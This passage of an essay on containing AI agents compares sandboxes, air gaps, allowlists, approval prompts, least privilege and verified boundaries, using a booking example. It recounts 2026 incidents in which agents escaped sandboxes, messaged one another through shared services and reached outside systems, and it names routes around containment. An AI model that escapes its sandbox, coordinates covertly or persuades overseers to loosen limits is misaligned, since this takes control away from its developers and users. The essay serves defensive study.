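Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose what to try next learns faster. Suppose a chemist wants to find a substance's melting point to the nearest degree within a range of 1,000 degrees. Testing temperatures at random could take around 1,000 attempts, while repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, began by learning to predict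 human moves but surpassed people only after playing against itself.

The economic argument has held up well, as products such as Claude Code show. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, laboratories make their systems act more like agents because users want it and it makes business sense. Branwen cites the opposing view from a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected narrow tools to win out economically despite the advantages of agents. Narrow tools are still common, but they have not kept general agents off the market.

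The argument about learning is a limited problem for containment, because a system can get the benefits of being an agent inside a sealed environment wherever a good simulation exists. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting on a simulated board and did not need the internet. This approach works well for software and mathematics, but not for running a business or calming a diplomatic crisis, because nobody can simulate the other people involved accurately enough.

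Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. If he is right, a developer that voluntarily contains its systems will keep losing business to those that don't. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies and countries that obeyed it.

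## Sandboxes, offline copies, allowlists and permissions

A developer can limit an AI agent's access by degrees, from running it on a computer with no outside connection to letting it act alone within narrow permissions. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described two ways to reduce the damage an agent can do, which are having people supervise its actions and having engineers restrict what it can do. Supervision depends on someone noticing a bad action. Restrictions work even when nobody is watching, but they also block some useful actions.

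Suppose a user asks an agent to book a two-night trip to a conference in Lisbon for at most £600. The conference dates are in the user's email, and someone will have to pay by card.

### Keeping the agent offline

An air gap, the strictest limit, physically separates a computer from every outside network, which blocks live websites, outgoing messages and purchases. People still carry files in and results out, so a hostile document can reach the agent and bad advice can reach the user. To plan the trip, the user would have to copy the right emails and current fares onto the machine, then make every booking by hand.

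Air gaps are also expensive. Most commercial models run in their developer's data centre, so a customer who wanted an air-gapped agent would need a model with downloadable weights and a computer powerful enough to run it. A developer already has the weights but needs machines reserved for the air-gapped agent. If those machines are busy only a fifth of the time, each hour of use costs about five times as much as on machines in constant use. Staff also have to bring in every software update by hand.

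An offline copy of the web lets an isolated agent read saved pages, though those pages can still mislead it. The developer has to pay for storage and updates, and the copy will lack most pages that require a login. The agent could use it to choose a neighbourhood in Lisbon, but not a flight, because fares and seat availability change too quickly.

A developer can also build an imitation airline site where an agent practises paying with a fake card. This is useful for training and testing, but a convincing imitation is hard to make. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an agent that behaves well on an imitation site may behave differently on a real one.

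A sandbox with no network isolates an agent using software, while an air gap uses physical separation. One common kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. If the software works, the sandbox blocks the same things as an air gap, but a flaw could let the agent out. Sandboxes are much cheaper because one real computer can run many of them and start a new one quickly. For the trip, the agent could compare fares in a spreadsheet that the user had downloaded, but it still couldn't book anything.

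Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products. Code that Claude writes in the ordinary chat service runs on Anthropic's servers, in a space that lasts for one session. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files on the user's computer and change those in its working folder, but blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that has access to little beyond the folder the user has chosen.

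The virtual machine caused problems that Anthropic discovered only once it was in use. Whenever it failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can now retrieve records afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

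### Limiting a live connection

An allowlist names the only sites, tools or actions that an agent may use. For the trip, it might contain one airline, two hotel chains and the user's email service. This blocks most of the web, including most pages that could carry an attack. An allowlist needs few resources to run, but someone has to maintain it, and the agent will miss a cheaper hotel that isn't on the list.

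Even a short allowlist can permit a lot, because it leaves open everything the approved sites let a visitor do. A hotel site may let customers post reviews, message other people and cancel old bookings, as well as book rooms. Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but after one of its own lists failed to stop data from leaving, it came to see each entry as granting every function the site offers.

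With read-only access, the agent could find the conference dates in the user's inbox and check today's fares, leaving the user to spend a few minutes paying. Anthropic writes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than an agent that can change live data. The remaining danger is that the agent leaks email, because it can see the whole inbox while it browses the web. A developer can reduce this danger by having the agent read email and browse the web in separate sessions, though this is somewhat less convenient.

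### Asking a person first

Under a human approval rule, a few chosen actions wait until a person agrees, and the agent can do everything else on its own. The booking agent could fill in the passenger's name, choose the seat and stop before payment. The user can then block the payment if they notice a mistake, and checking takes only a minute or so. But if the agent asks while the user is asleep, the fare may be gone before they answer.

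The main weakness of permission prompts is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate. Claude Code originally required approval for every command, file change and use of the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless.

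Asking less often can make people more careful. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful one comes up every ten days on average. A tired user who stops one harmful request in five will let one through about every 12 days. If the agent asks only about the five most serious actions each day, and the user stops nine harmful requests in ten, one gets through about every 100 days. This works only if the harmful requests are among the five, so the developer has to choose well which actions need approval.

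*17,600 Actions*, a post by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, recommends explicit approval for actions that are destructive or affect outside systems, and very little friction for routine, reversible ones. A sandbox helps to separate the two, because nobody needs to approve an action that can't affect anything outside it. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84%, so the stricter limit also made the product more convenient.

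Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts this will last, because mistakes get harder to notice as agents run more ambitious commands or as several agents work at once.

Another solution is to let a second AI model approve the safer actions. It doesn't get tired, but it can make mistakes. Anthropic's version misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted.

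People also need to understand the requests they approve. A programmer may be able to judge a line of code, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. A request to pay for a ticket is easier to judge if it states the price, the dates and whether the ticket is refundable. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should take those details from the payment itself, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

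### Giving the agent only what the task needs

To apply the rule of least privilege, the user could give the booking agent a virtual card that works once, at one airline, for no more than £600. The agent would see only emails about the conference, and its access would end that evening. It could then finish the booking alone, and a hijacker could waste the £600 but couldn't access the user's savings.

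The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, points out that a sandbox can control whether an agent reaches a service, but not what the agent does there. In CoSAI's example, a gym agent's permissions specified which part of a booking system it could use, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to specify the person, the action, the thing acted on and the conditions. Permissions should also narrow each time one agent passes work to another. For example, an agent that only compares hotels does not need the user's payment card.

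The agent may not need to see the password or card number it uses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) helped release sandboxes that give the agent only a placeholder. Software outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret when a request goes to an approved site, so the agent never has the secret and can't reveal it, whatever its reason for trying.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that agents should follow rules long used in operating systems. An operating system doesn't trust the programs that people run on it. A protected core, the kernel, decides which of the programs' requests to carry out. In this analogy, the language model is an untrusted user, and the software that runs its tools should act as the kernel.

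Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents that people run on their own computers. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same working memory. They also ran the code that limits file access with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so a fault in one could affect the other. Established techniques would fix many of the weaknesses, though the researchers consider some features insecure by design. They also point out that a model may not follow security rules written into its instructions. For example, an agent told to spend at most £600 could still spend more unless the bank enforces a limit on the card.

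Least privilege takes effort to set up. Many services offer only broad permissions, such as access to a whole inbox or none of it, and people can't always predict what a task will require. For example, an agent that books a flight with a single-use card can't buy another ticket if the airline cancels the flight.

The table compares the limits on the Lisbon trip. The times are rough guesses, and the last column assumes that the limit itself holds.

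| Limit | What the agent does | What the user does | Worst likely result of a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Plans from files the user brings | Gathers fares and books everything, one hour | A bad plan |
| Offline copy of the web | Also compares districts and hotels | Checks prices and books, 45 minutes | A bad plan |
| Sandbox with no network | Analyses fares the user has downloaded | Downloads fares and books, 45 minutes | A bad plan and damaged files in the sandbox |
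| Allowlist, with full logins and card | Books everything on approved sites | Nothing | Unwanted purchases up to the card's limit, and leaked email |
| Read-only access | Finds the dates and live fares | Pays, ten minutes | Leaked email |
| Approval before payment | Prepares the whole booking | Checks and agrees, one minute | Leaked email, and a bad booking if the user doesn't read the request |
| Least privilege | Books everything within narrow limits | Sets the limits, five minutes | £600 and a few emails about the conference |

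A sensible design for a booking agent would combine the last four. An allowlist alone works poorly because it limits only which sites the agent can visit.

### The condition every sandbox depends on

A sandbox contains an agent only if all of the agent's effects on the outside world pass through the guarded boundary. For example, a spending limit on a virtual card doesn't cover every payment if the user's own card is saved in a hotel account that the agent can open. The user wanted to cap the agent's total spending, and the limit doesn't do that, even though it still works as the bank designed it.

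Engineers therefore have to list every way an agent can affect anything, including through logs, shared folders and the tools that monitor it. This is easier when there are few connections and they are guarded by standard, well-tested software. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was one it built itself. Standard software has been attacked and repaired for years, which is far more testing than the few weeks a company's own addition may have had.

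Services that several tasks share weaken the condition. If 100 agents work in separate sandboxes but can all read from and write to one file store, something one agent writes can change what another does, even if each sandbox is sound. The store connects all 4,950 possible pairs of agents. For security purposes, the agents are then one system with a single boundary, which may be unguarded.

In 2026, agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI used a shared service to leave one another messages and divide up work, as the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

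Developers can make shared services read-only for the agents, or give each task a fresh copy and delete it afterwards. *deepy's shortform*, a post on a forum about AI risk, argues that read-only access should be easy to set up because agents only need to read from such services. Separate copies take more storage and time, but they make it easier to work out which agent did what.

Neither remedy suits personal agents. Green warns, in a passage that Willison quotes, that email, chat and shared documents could connect these agents in the same way, letting harmful instructions spread from one to the next like a computer worm. An email service is pointless if nobody can write to it, and the people who run these agents don't work for one company that could redesign the connections between them. The best protection for these agents is probably to limit what they may do after reading a message from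 a stranger.

### What a machine-checked boundary guarantees

Engineers usually test a boundary by trying to get past it, which can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead proved that one boundary enforces its rules whatever requests the AI system sends. They worked on the framework, the ordinary software that receives and carries out the model's requests.

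A simplified payment tool shows how such a proof works. The tool starts with £0 spent. When the agent asks to pay an amount *x*, and the total spent so far is *s*, the tool follows one rule:

- If *s* + *x* ≤ 600, pay and record the new total.
- Otherwise refuse, and leave the total as it was.

The total starts below the £600 limit or at it, and the tool makes a payment only if the new total would not exceed that limit. The total therefore stays within the limit, however many requests the agent makes and in whatever order.

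This argument doesn't depend on the agent's aims or intelligence. Moon and Varshney likewise treat the AI system as something that might produce any request the framework accepts, so the proof applies equally to a helpful model, a hostile one and a random number generator. It doesn't require predicting what the system will do, so it doesn't conflict with the 2021 impossibility proof, which concerned perfect prediction.

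Real software is more complicated than the payment tool, so the proof has two parts. Moon and Varshney first describe a simple model of the framework and prove that no sequence of requests can make it break the policy. They then prove that every step of a more detailed version matches a permitted step of the simple one. A program called Dafny checks both parts, then translates the verified version into executable code.

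They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents that accepts four kinds of action. The proof guarantees three things:

- The agent reads files only in its assigned folder.
- It uses only tools on an allowlist.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

Checking each part took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Claude models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, which have traditionally required a great deal of expert work.

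The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the framework. It doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, faults in the hardware or any direct network connection, so Moon and Varshney recommend placing a sandbox underneath. The proof doesn't weaken as AI improves, but the layers below it might, so the sandbox matters most for very capable agents, which are the most likely to find flaws in those layers.

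The proof also doesn't cover whether a permitted action is wise or an answer is true. For example, the payment tool would let the agent book an affordable flight on the wrong day. Nor does the guarantee cover deception and manipulation, because a rule about types of action doesn't apply to the meaning of what an agent writes. If an agent may run any command, the guarantee is worth very little, since that one permitted action includes almost every other.

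Someone also has to write the right policy. In one experiment, an AI system that could see the framework's code wrote a policy that was true only because it covered nothing, like a rule that every recorded payment must be under £600 in a system that records no payments. The policy passed every automatic check. Moon and Varshney propose another check for this error, but a person should still read the policy and ask whether it forbids what they are worried about.

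### Safety cases that rest on access limits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two.

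This method is poorly suited to AI systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't check it against a full design. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model after the company has assessed it.

A case based on access avoids some of these difficulties. Its main claim is about what the system can reach, not about what it knows or wants. For the Lisbon trip, the user might want to show that the agent can't cost them more than £600:

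| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the virtual card | A search for other cards and saved accounts that the agent can use |
| The bank refuses payments above the limit | The bank's terms and a test payment |
| The agent can't raise the limit | The limit needs a separate login that the agent doesn't have |
| Nothing else the agent may do costs more | A list of its permissions, including cancellations |

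The argument fails if any one of these four claims is false. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each claim can, in the worst case, be only 80% sure that all four are true. That may be enough for a low-stakes decision, but not for a model that could attack a power grid. A reviewer who is 99.9% sure of each claim can be at least 99.6% sure of all four.

If the agent's supplier replaces the model, the evidence about the bank remains valid, whereas honesty tests would have to be repeated on the new model. But a new model that is better at finding software flaws may weaken the third claim, so a developer who relies on access limits still has to test whether the model can break them. The case also has to cover the people who control the limits, since an agent might persuade one of them to change a limit.

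### Whether sandboxing is enough for the most capable agents

The intrusion on Hugging Face in July 2026 started a dispute about whether any sandbox short of an air gap can hold the most capable agents. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, said developers now need a true air gap because agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of protection. It also quotes Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl, who said developers should "definitely" consider one. Both work for companies that sell security services.

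Independent evidence supports part of their case. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted a test which found that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. Virtual machine software has many features, and any of them might contain a flaw.

Other specialists blame poor engineering. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thought a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way, and that the incident surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. On this view, a well-built sandbox might still work. In the forum post, deepy favours several strong layers of isolation, which would remove the weakest points without a literal air gap.

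Green's account of the incident gives some support to both sides. An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving a message for others in late May, but the company did not act until early July, which is a failure of management more than of sandboxing. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws, which better management alone would not have removed. In September, after the July disclosure, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model because another agent had reached an outside system.

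The dispute may be impossible to settle without a better way to measure how well sandboxes contain agents. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one. If no agent has escaped a sandbox, it may be excellent, or no capable agent may have tried. Even if 300 serious attempts all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, and a developer may run millions of tasks. Testers would also have to repeat the attempts for each new model.

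The case for an air gap seems strong when a developer is training or testing models that are good at hacking. The developer owns the machines, can supply offline copies of what the model needs, and would otherwise be putting other people's systems at risk. The case is much weaker for products. A booking agent needs internet access to make bookings, so its safety has to come from narrow permissions.

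For this second situation, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies treat models as they treat employees with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control even if they mean well. Companies already give such employees an identity and limited privileges, and record what they do. He argues that the controls on a model must be outside the model, where it can't change them, and that a company remains responsible whatever assurances the model's supplier has given.

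Nadella accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that a company may have one system it doesn't understand monitoring another. He therefore wants ordinary, predictable software to enforce the limits. His seven rules also include an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

This is sensible advice, and most of it is established security practice. Microsoft sells many of the tools that companies would use to follow it. The comparison with employees is also limited, because an employee works at human speed and has a job to lose. If an agent takes two actions a second and a person needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have taken 600 actions. In many cases, software would have to stop the agent automatically. Stopping halfway can also cause problems, such as when the agent has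 paid for a non-refundable flight but not yet found a hotel. A careful designer would have it reserve both before paying for either.

deepy suggests that better sandboxes could increase the risk of catastrophe, because a company that has paused its work after a model escaped may resume once its security improves, without having learned how to give its models safe aims. Stricter conditions for resuming would be a better response to this risk than leaving sandboxes weak, since the next escape might do far more damage than the last.

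## What companies and legislators have done about internet access

In 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training, then resumed it with an offline copy of the web in place of the live internet. Its products stayed connected throughout. Companies had spent the previous three years giving their AI products more and more access, and most of their reasons still apply.

### Search and plugins

ChatGPT could not look anything up online when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft put a chatbot built on an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft wanted to take customers from Google, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Microsoft also wanted to improve search. It estimated in its announcement, *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*, that half of the world's 10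 billion daily searches went unanswered, because search engines were good at finding websites but bad at complex questions.

Within days, the chatbot was insulting and threatening some users who had long conversations with it. Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and began relaxing the limit four days later. It did not restrict the chatbot's internet access, which was reasonable because the problem was how the chatbot talked to users.

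OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, a month before Tegmark's essay. A plugin connected the chatbot to another company's service, such as Expedia for travel or Instacart for groceries. In *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI compared them to "eyes and ears" that would give the model information too recent, too personal or too specific to be in its training data. OpenAI admitted that plugins could also help people do harm. Its testers had found ways to make plugins that lacked safeguards send fraudulent emails.

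The safeguards were similar to WebGPT's. ChatGPT's browser could fetch pages but not fill in forms, and the tool that ran its code had no internet access. OpenAI wrote that this restriction made the code tool less useful but was the right initial trade-off.

In July 2023, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's browser for copyright reasons, because it could show users paywalled articles. The company brought it back in late September. A company can evidently disconnect a popular product from the internet when it has a strong enough reason.

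### Agents that click, send and buy

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The company argued in *Developing a computer use model* that it was better to introduce this skill while its models were still fairly weak, so that it could deal with safety problems before the stakes rose. Defenders of WebGPT had made a similar argument.

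Anthropic also said that, for safety reasons, it did not let the model access the internet while training it to use a computer. The model trained on simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor. The practice of training a model offline and releasing it in a product with internet access is therefore at least two years old.

OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser that could order groceries or book a restaurant table. It asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, handed control back to the user to enter passwords and card numbers, and refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could also connect to a user's email. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised people to give it only the access a task required and not to use it yet for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal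 information.

OpenAI's newest agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. According to Fortune's December article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. Three and a half years before the launch, OpenAI's browser could not fill in a form.

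### Products that start offline

Coding agents have been an exception. When OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked on a task. Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn access on. Altman wrote that access was off by default and involved complex trade-offs, and that people should read about the risks first. Users could limit the agent to a list of sites and to read-only requests. Claude Code's sandbox likewise blocks network access unless the user allows it.

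This arrangement suits programming because the agent starts with most of what it needs in the project's own files. A setup step can download any extra software before the agent begins. An AI agent that books travel would have to request access immediately if it started offline.

Turning internet access off by default mainly protects people who never think about the setting. It does much less to protect the people who use agents most, since they have the most to gain from turning access on. An offline product can also quickly gain optional internet access, as Codex did.

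### OpenAI's two pauses

After the intrusion on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level roughly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

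The rating mattered because of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under its rules, a model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

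On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

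OpenAI did not give a total cost, but it estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A laboratory that spent $500 million on running models in training and tests would therefore pay about $100 million more to monitor them, which is a lot of money but small compared with the cost of abandoning the work.

The August measures included stronger sandboxes and network barriers, which OpenAI designed so that a single break-in would not give a model unauthorised internet access. On 20 September, a configuration error still gave a research model limited access. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether and said it would not resume training until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August measures had been insufficient.

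Reports give different dates for this lapse. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early version of a Reuters story, gives 2 September. A later version, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month. OpenAI's technical report, which Kahn cites, gives 20 September, and the company's November account dates the start of the pause to the same day. The 2 September date is probably a typing error.

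OpenAI handled the second case much better than the first. Its monitors detected the model's access, and it paused training the same day and published a report five days later. Before the July intrusion, it had taken more than a month to act on a warning sign that one of its teams had seen.

### Training on a stored web

OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It explained the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Models in training now search and browse a large collection of stored pages and have no access to live sites. This closely resembles the arrangement in Tegmark's story about Prometheus.

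*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models need to practise finding information and operating websites, and that training without any web tasks would no longer resemble the work they do later. The stored web preserves most of this practice.

The new rule falls short of an air gap. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. OpenAI intends to keep the rule until its security is stronger, and did not commit to training offline permanently.

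Some people wondered why this took so long. 程 quotes a security engineer at OpenAI as saying that every post they wrote drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't just cut the connection. Another commenter joked that their broadband provider disconnected people more reliably than OpenAI's PhDs did.

OpenAI had used offline computers before, but to protect its technology from people. In 2024 it proposed that AI systems should be able to operate isolated from untrusted networks, as one of several measures against the theft of model weights, according to The Decoder. By 2025 it kept some of its technology on offline computers and had a "deny-by-default" internet policy, Dataconomy reported. Protections against theft do not necessarily stop a model from getting out, because a model, unlike a thief, starts inside the system and may have permission to run code there.

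A model trained only offline might learn that submitting a form is harmless, because nothing it does on a stored page or an imitation site affects anyone. On a real site, that habit could lead to incidents like the Philadelphia police tip. A developer can reduce this risk by penalising reckless acts in training as if the site were real, but it has to anticipate which acts would be reckless.

OpenAI can also stop a model faster than before. In August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. At two actions a second, an agent could take 7,200 actions in that hour. By November, the system paused work automatically if a model reached the internet, and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens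 model safeguards after security incident*. An agent could take about 70 actions in that time, which is far fewer but still enough to do damage.

These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only some of its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in 2026 and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published in October.

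### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic announced on 9 October that it had cut live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The announcement came two weeks before OpenAI's, in response to milder cases than the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed in July. Cutting access only in cybersecurity tests would not have prevented the police tip, which came from an ordinary web-browsing task.

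A rule that covers only a developer's own tests also misses tests that other organisations build or run. Anthropic found that the same outside partner had built the tests in all four of its cybersecurity incidents. Meta blamed a similar incident with a model in development on a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A developer that wants all its tests offline has to write that requirement into its contracts and check that its partners follow it.

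OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only large developers to have publicly announced such a rule. Others may already train and test offline without saying so. If any of them train or test online, outsiders will probably find out only when something goes wrong.

### Why the products stayed connected

OpenAI writes that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, because a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. EconoTimes describes the conditions at each stage.

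| Stage | Internet access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Stored web only | Sandboxes, network barriers, monitoring of all activity |
| Use by OpenAI's employees | Live internet and company systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Live internet | More safety tests, a review of alerts from employees' use, and testing by outside parties |

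There are other reasons to be stricter during training and testing. If a model earns a higher reward by misusing a live connection, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so again. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while it works for a customer, so one bad act doesn't make the next more likely. Testers also remove safeguards and ask models to carry out attacks, which a company wouldn't do with a product.

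Developers can also learn from releasing a model. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that lessons from use could improve its tests and safeguards before it gave more people access. This is a good argument for releasing a model to a few users first, but a weaker one for giving it broad internet access, because a developer could learn many of the same lessons from an agent with read-only access.

The commercial reasons are probably stronger than any of these. Customers can't see whether a model trained on live or stored pages, so training offline takes a company time and engineering work but loses it few sales. A personal assistant without internet access would lose most of its customers. OpenAI launched Dots in the same month that it stopped training its most capable models because one had reached the internet. The main competitor to Dots was Meta's agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,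 said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

Competition also affects training. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for collective action by the leading laboratories on the pace of development, and for government measures that change their incentives. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's November article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

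OpenAI's pauses, which lasted about 25 days altogether, show that a company can still stop on its own, at least for short periods. The company was still releasing leading models that autumn. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of this.

### Whether the split makes sense

Restricting live internet access during training but allowing it after release is easy to defend if finished models are much safer than unfinished ones. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model would have blocked three of its incidents, which supports that assumption. The restriction is also less of a problem in training, where a stored copy of the web is a good substitute for the live one, than it would be for a customer who wants to book a flight.

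But a product performs far more tasks than a model in testing. Suppose a finished model is 1,000 times less likely than a test model to do something seriously harmful on any one task, but customers give it 100,000 times as many tasks. It would then cause 100 times as many serious incidents. These numbers are invented, but a much lower rate of harm per task does not by itself guarantee fewer incidents. Products also face more prompt injection than a model training on a stored copy of the web.

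The models OpenAI sells may be at least as capable as the ones it keeps contained. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both on sale, as Critical for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI halted much of its work on an earlier Astra model because it might reach that rating. The case for connecting the newer models to the internet therefore depends on their safety training and safeguards, and on how well OpenAI has tested both.

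Those tests have become harder to interpret, because keeping them offline makes them less like ordinary use, and the gap in behaviour that Hsu and Arnesen measured could widen. A model could pass every offline test and still behave unexpectedly once it is connected to the internet. OpenAI's middle stage partly addresses this, since employees use the model online before the public does. But employees are a small and unusual group of users, and their work gives the model access to the company's own systems, which may include the most valuable things it could steal or damage.

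Gradual release would fit the evidence better than going from no access to full access at once. A developer could first let a finished model read live web pages without logging in, then give it write access to a few services where mistakes are reversible, and add payments and email last. Each step would provide evidence about the next and limit the harm if the model behaves unexpectedly badly. Products gained these kinds of access in roughly this order between 2023 and 2026, but mostly from one generation of models to the next. A new model now often gets all of its predecessor's connections on the day it takes over.

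### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

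Limiting a model to the company's own employees would eliminate most misuse by the public. It would also make the model easier to monitor and switch off, since it would have a few thousand users instead of hundreds of millions. But it would reduce the risk from misalignment much less, because employees would want to use the model for the company's most sensitive work, such as writing the code that trains its successor. A model doing that work could cause serious harm even if it never opened a public website.

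Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and added that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Internal use would also hide problems from the customers, journalists and independent researchers who find many faults in released models. It would give the company an advantage over everyone else, which is the danger Bostrom saw in an oracle. Internal use would therefore need more outside inspection than a normal release, though companies would have less commercial reason to accept it.

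### Bills before Congress

The incidents quickly led to proposals for new laws in Washington. By August, members of Congress were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office. By early December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

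The proposals differ in what else they would do:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
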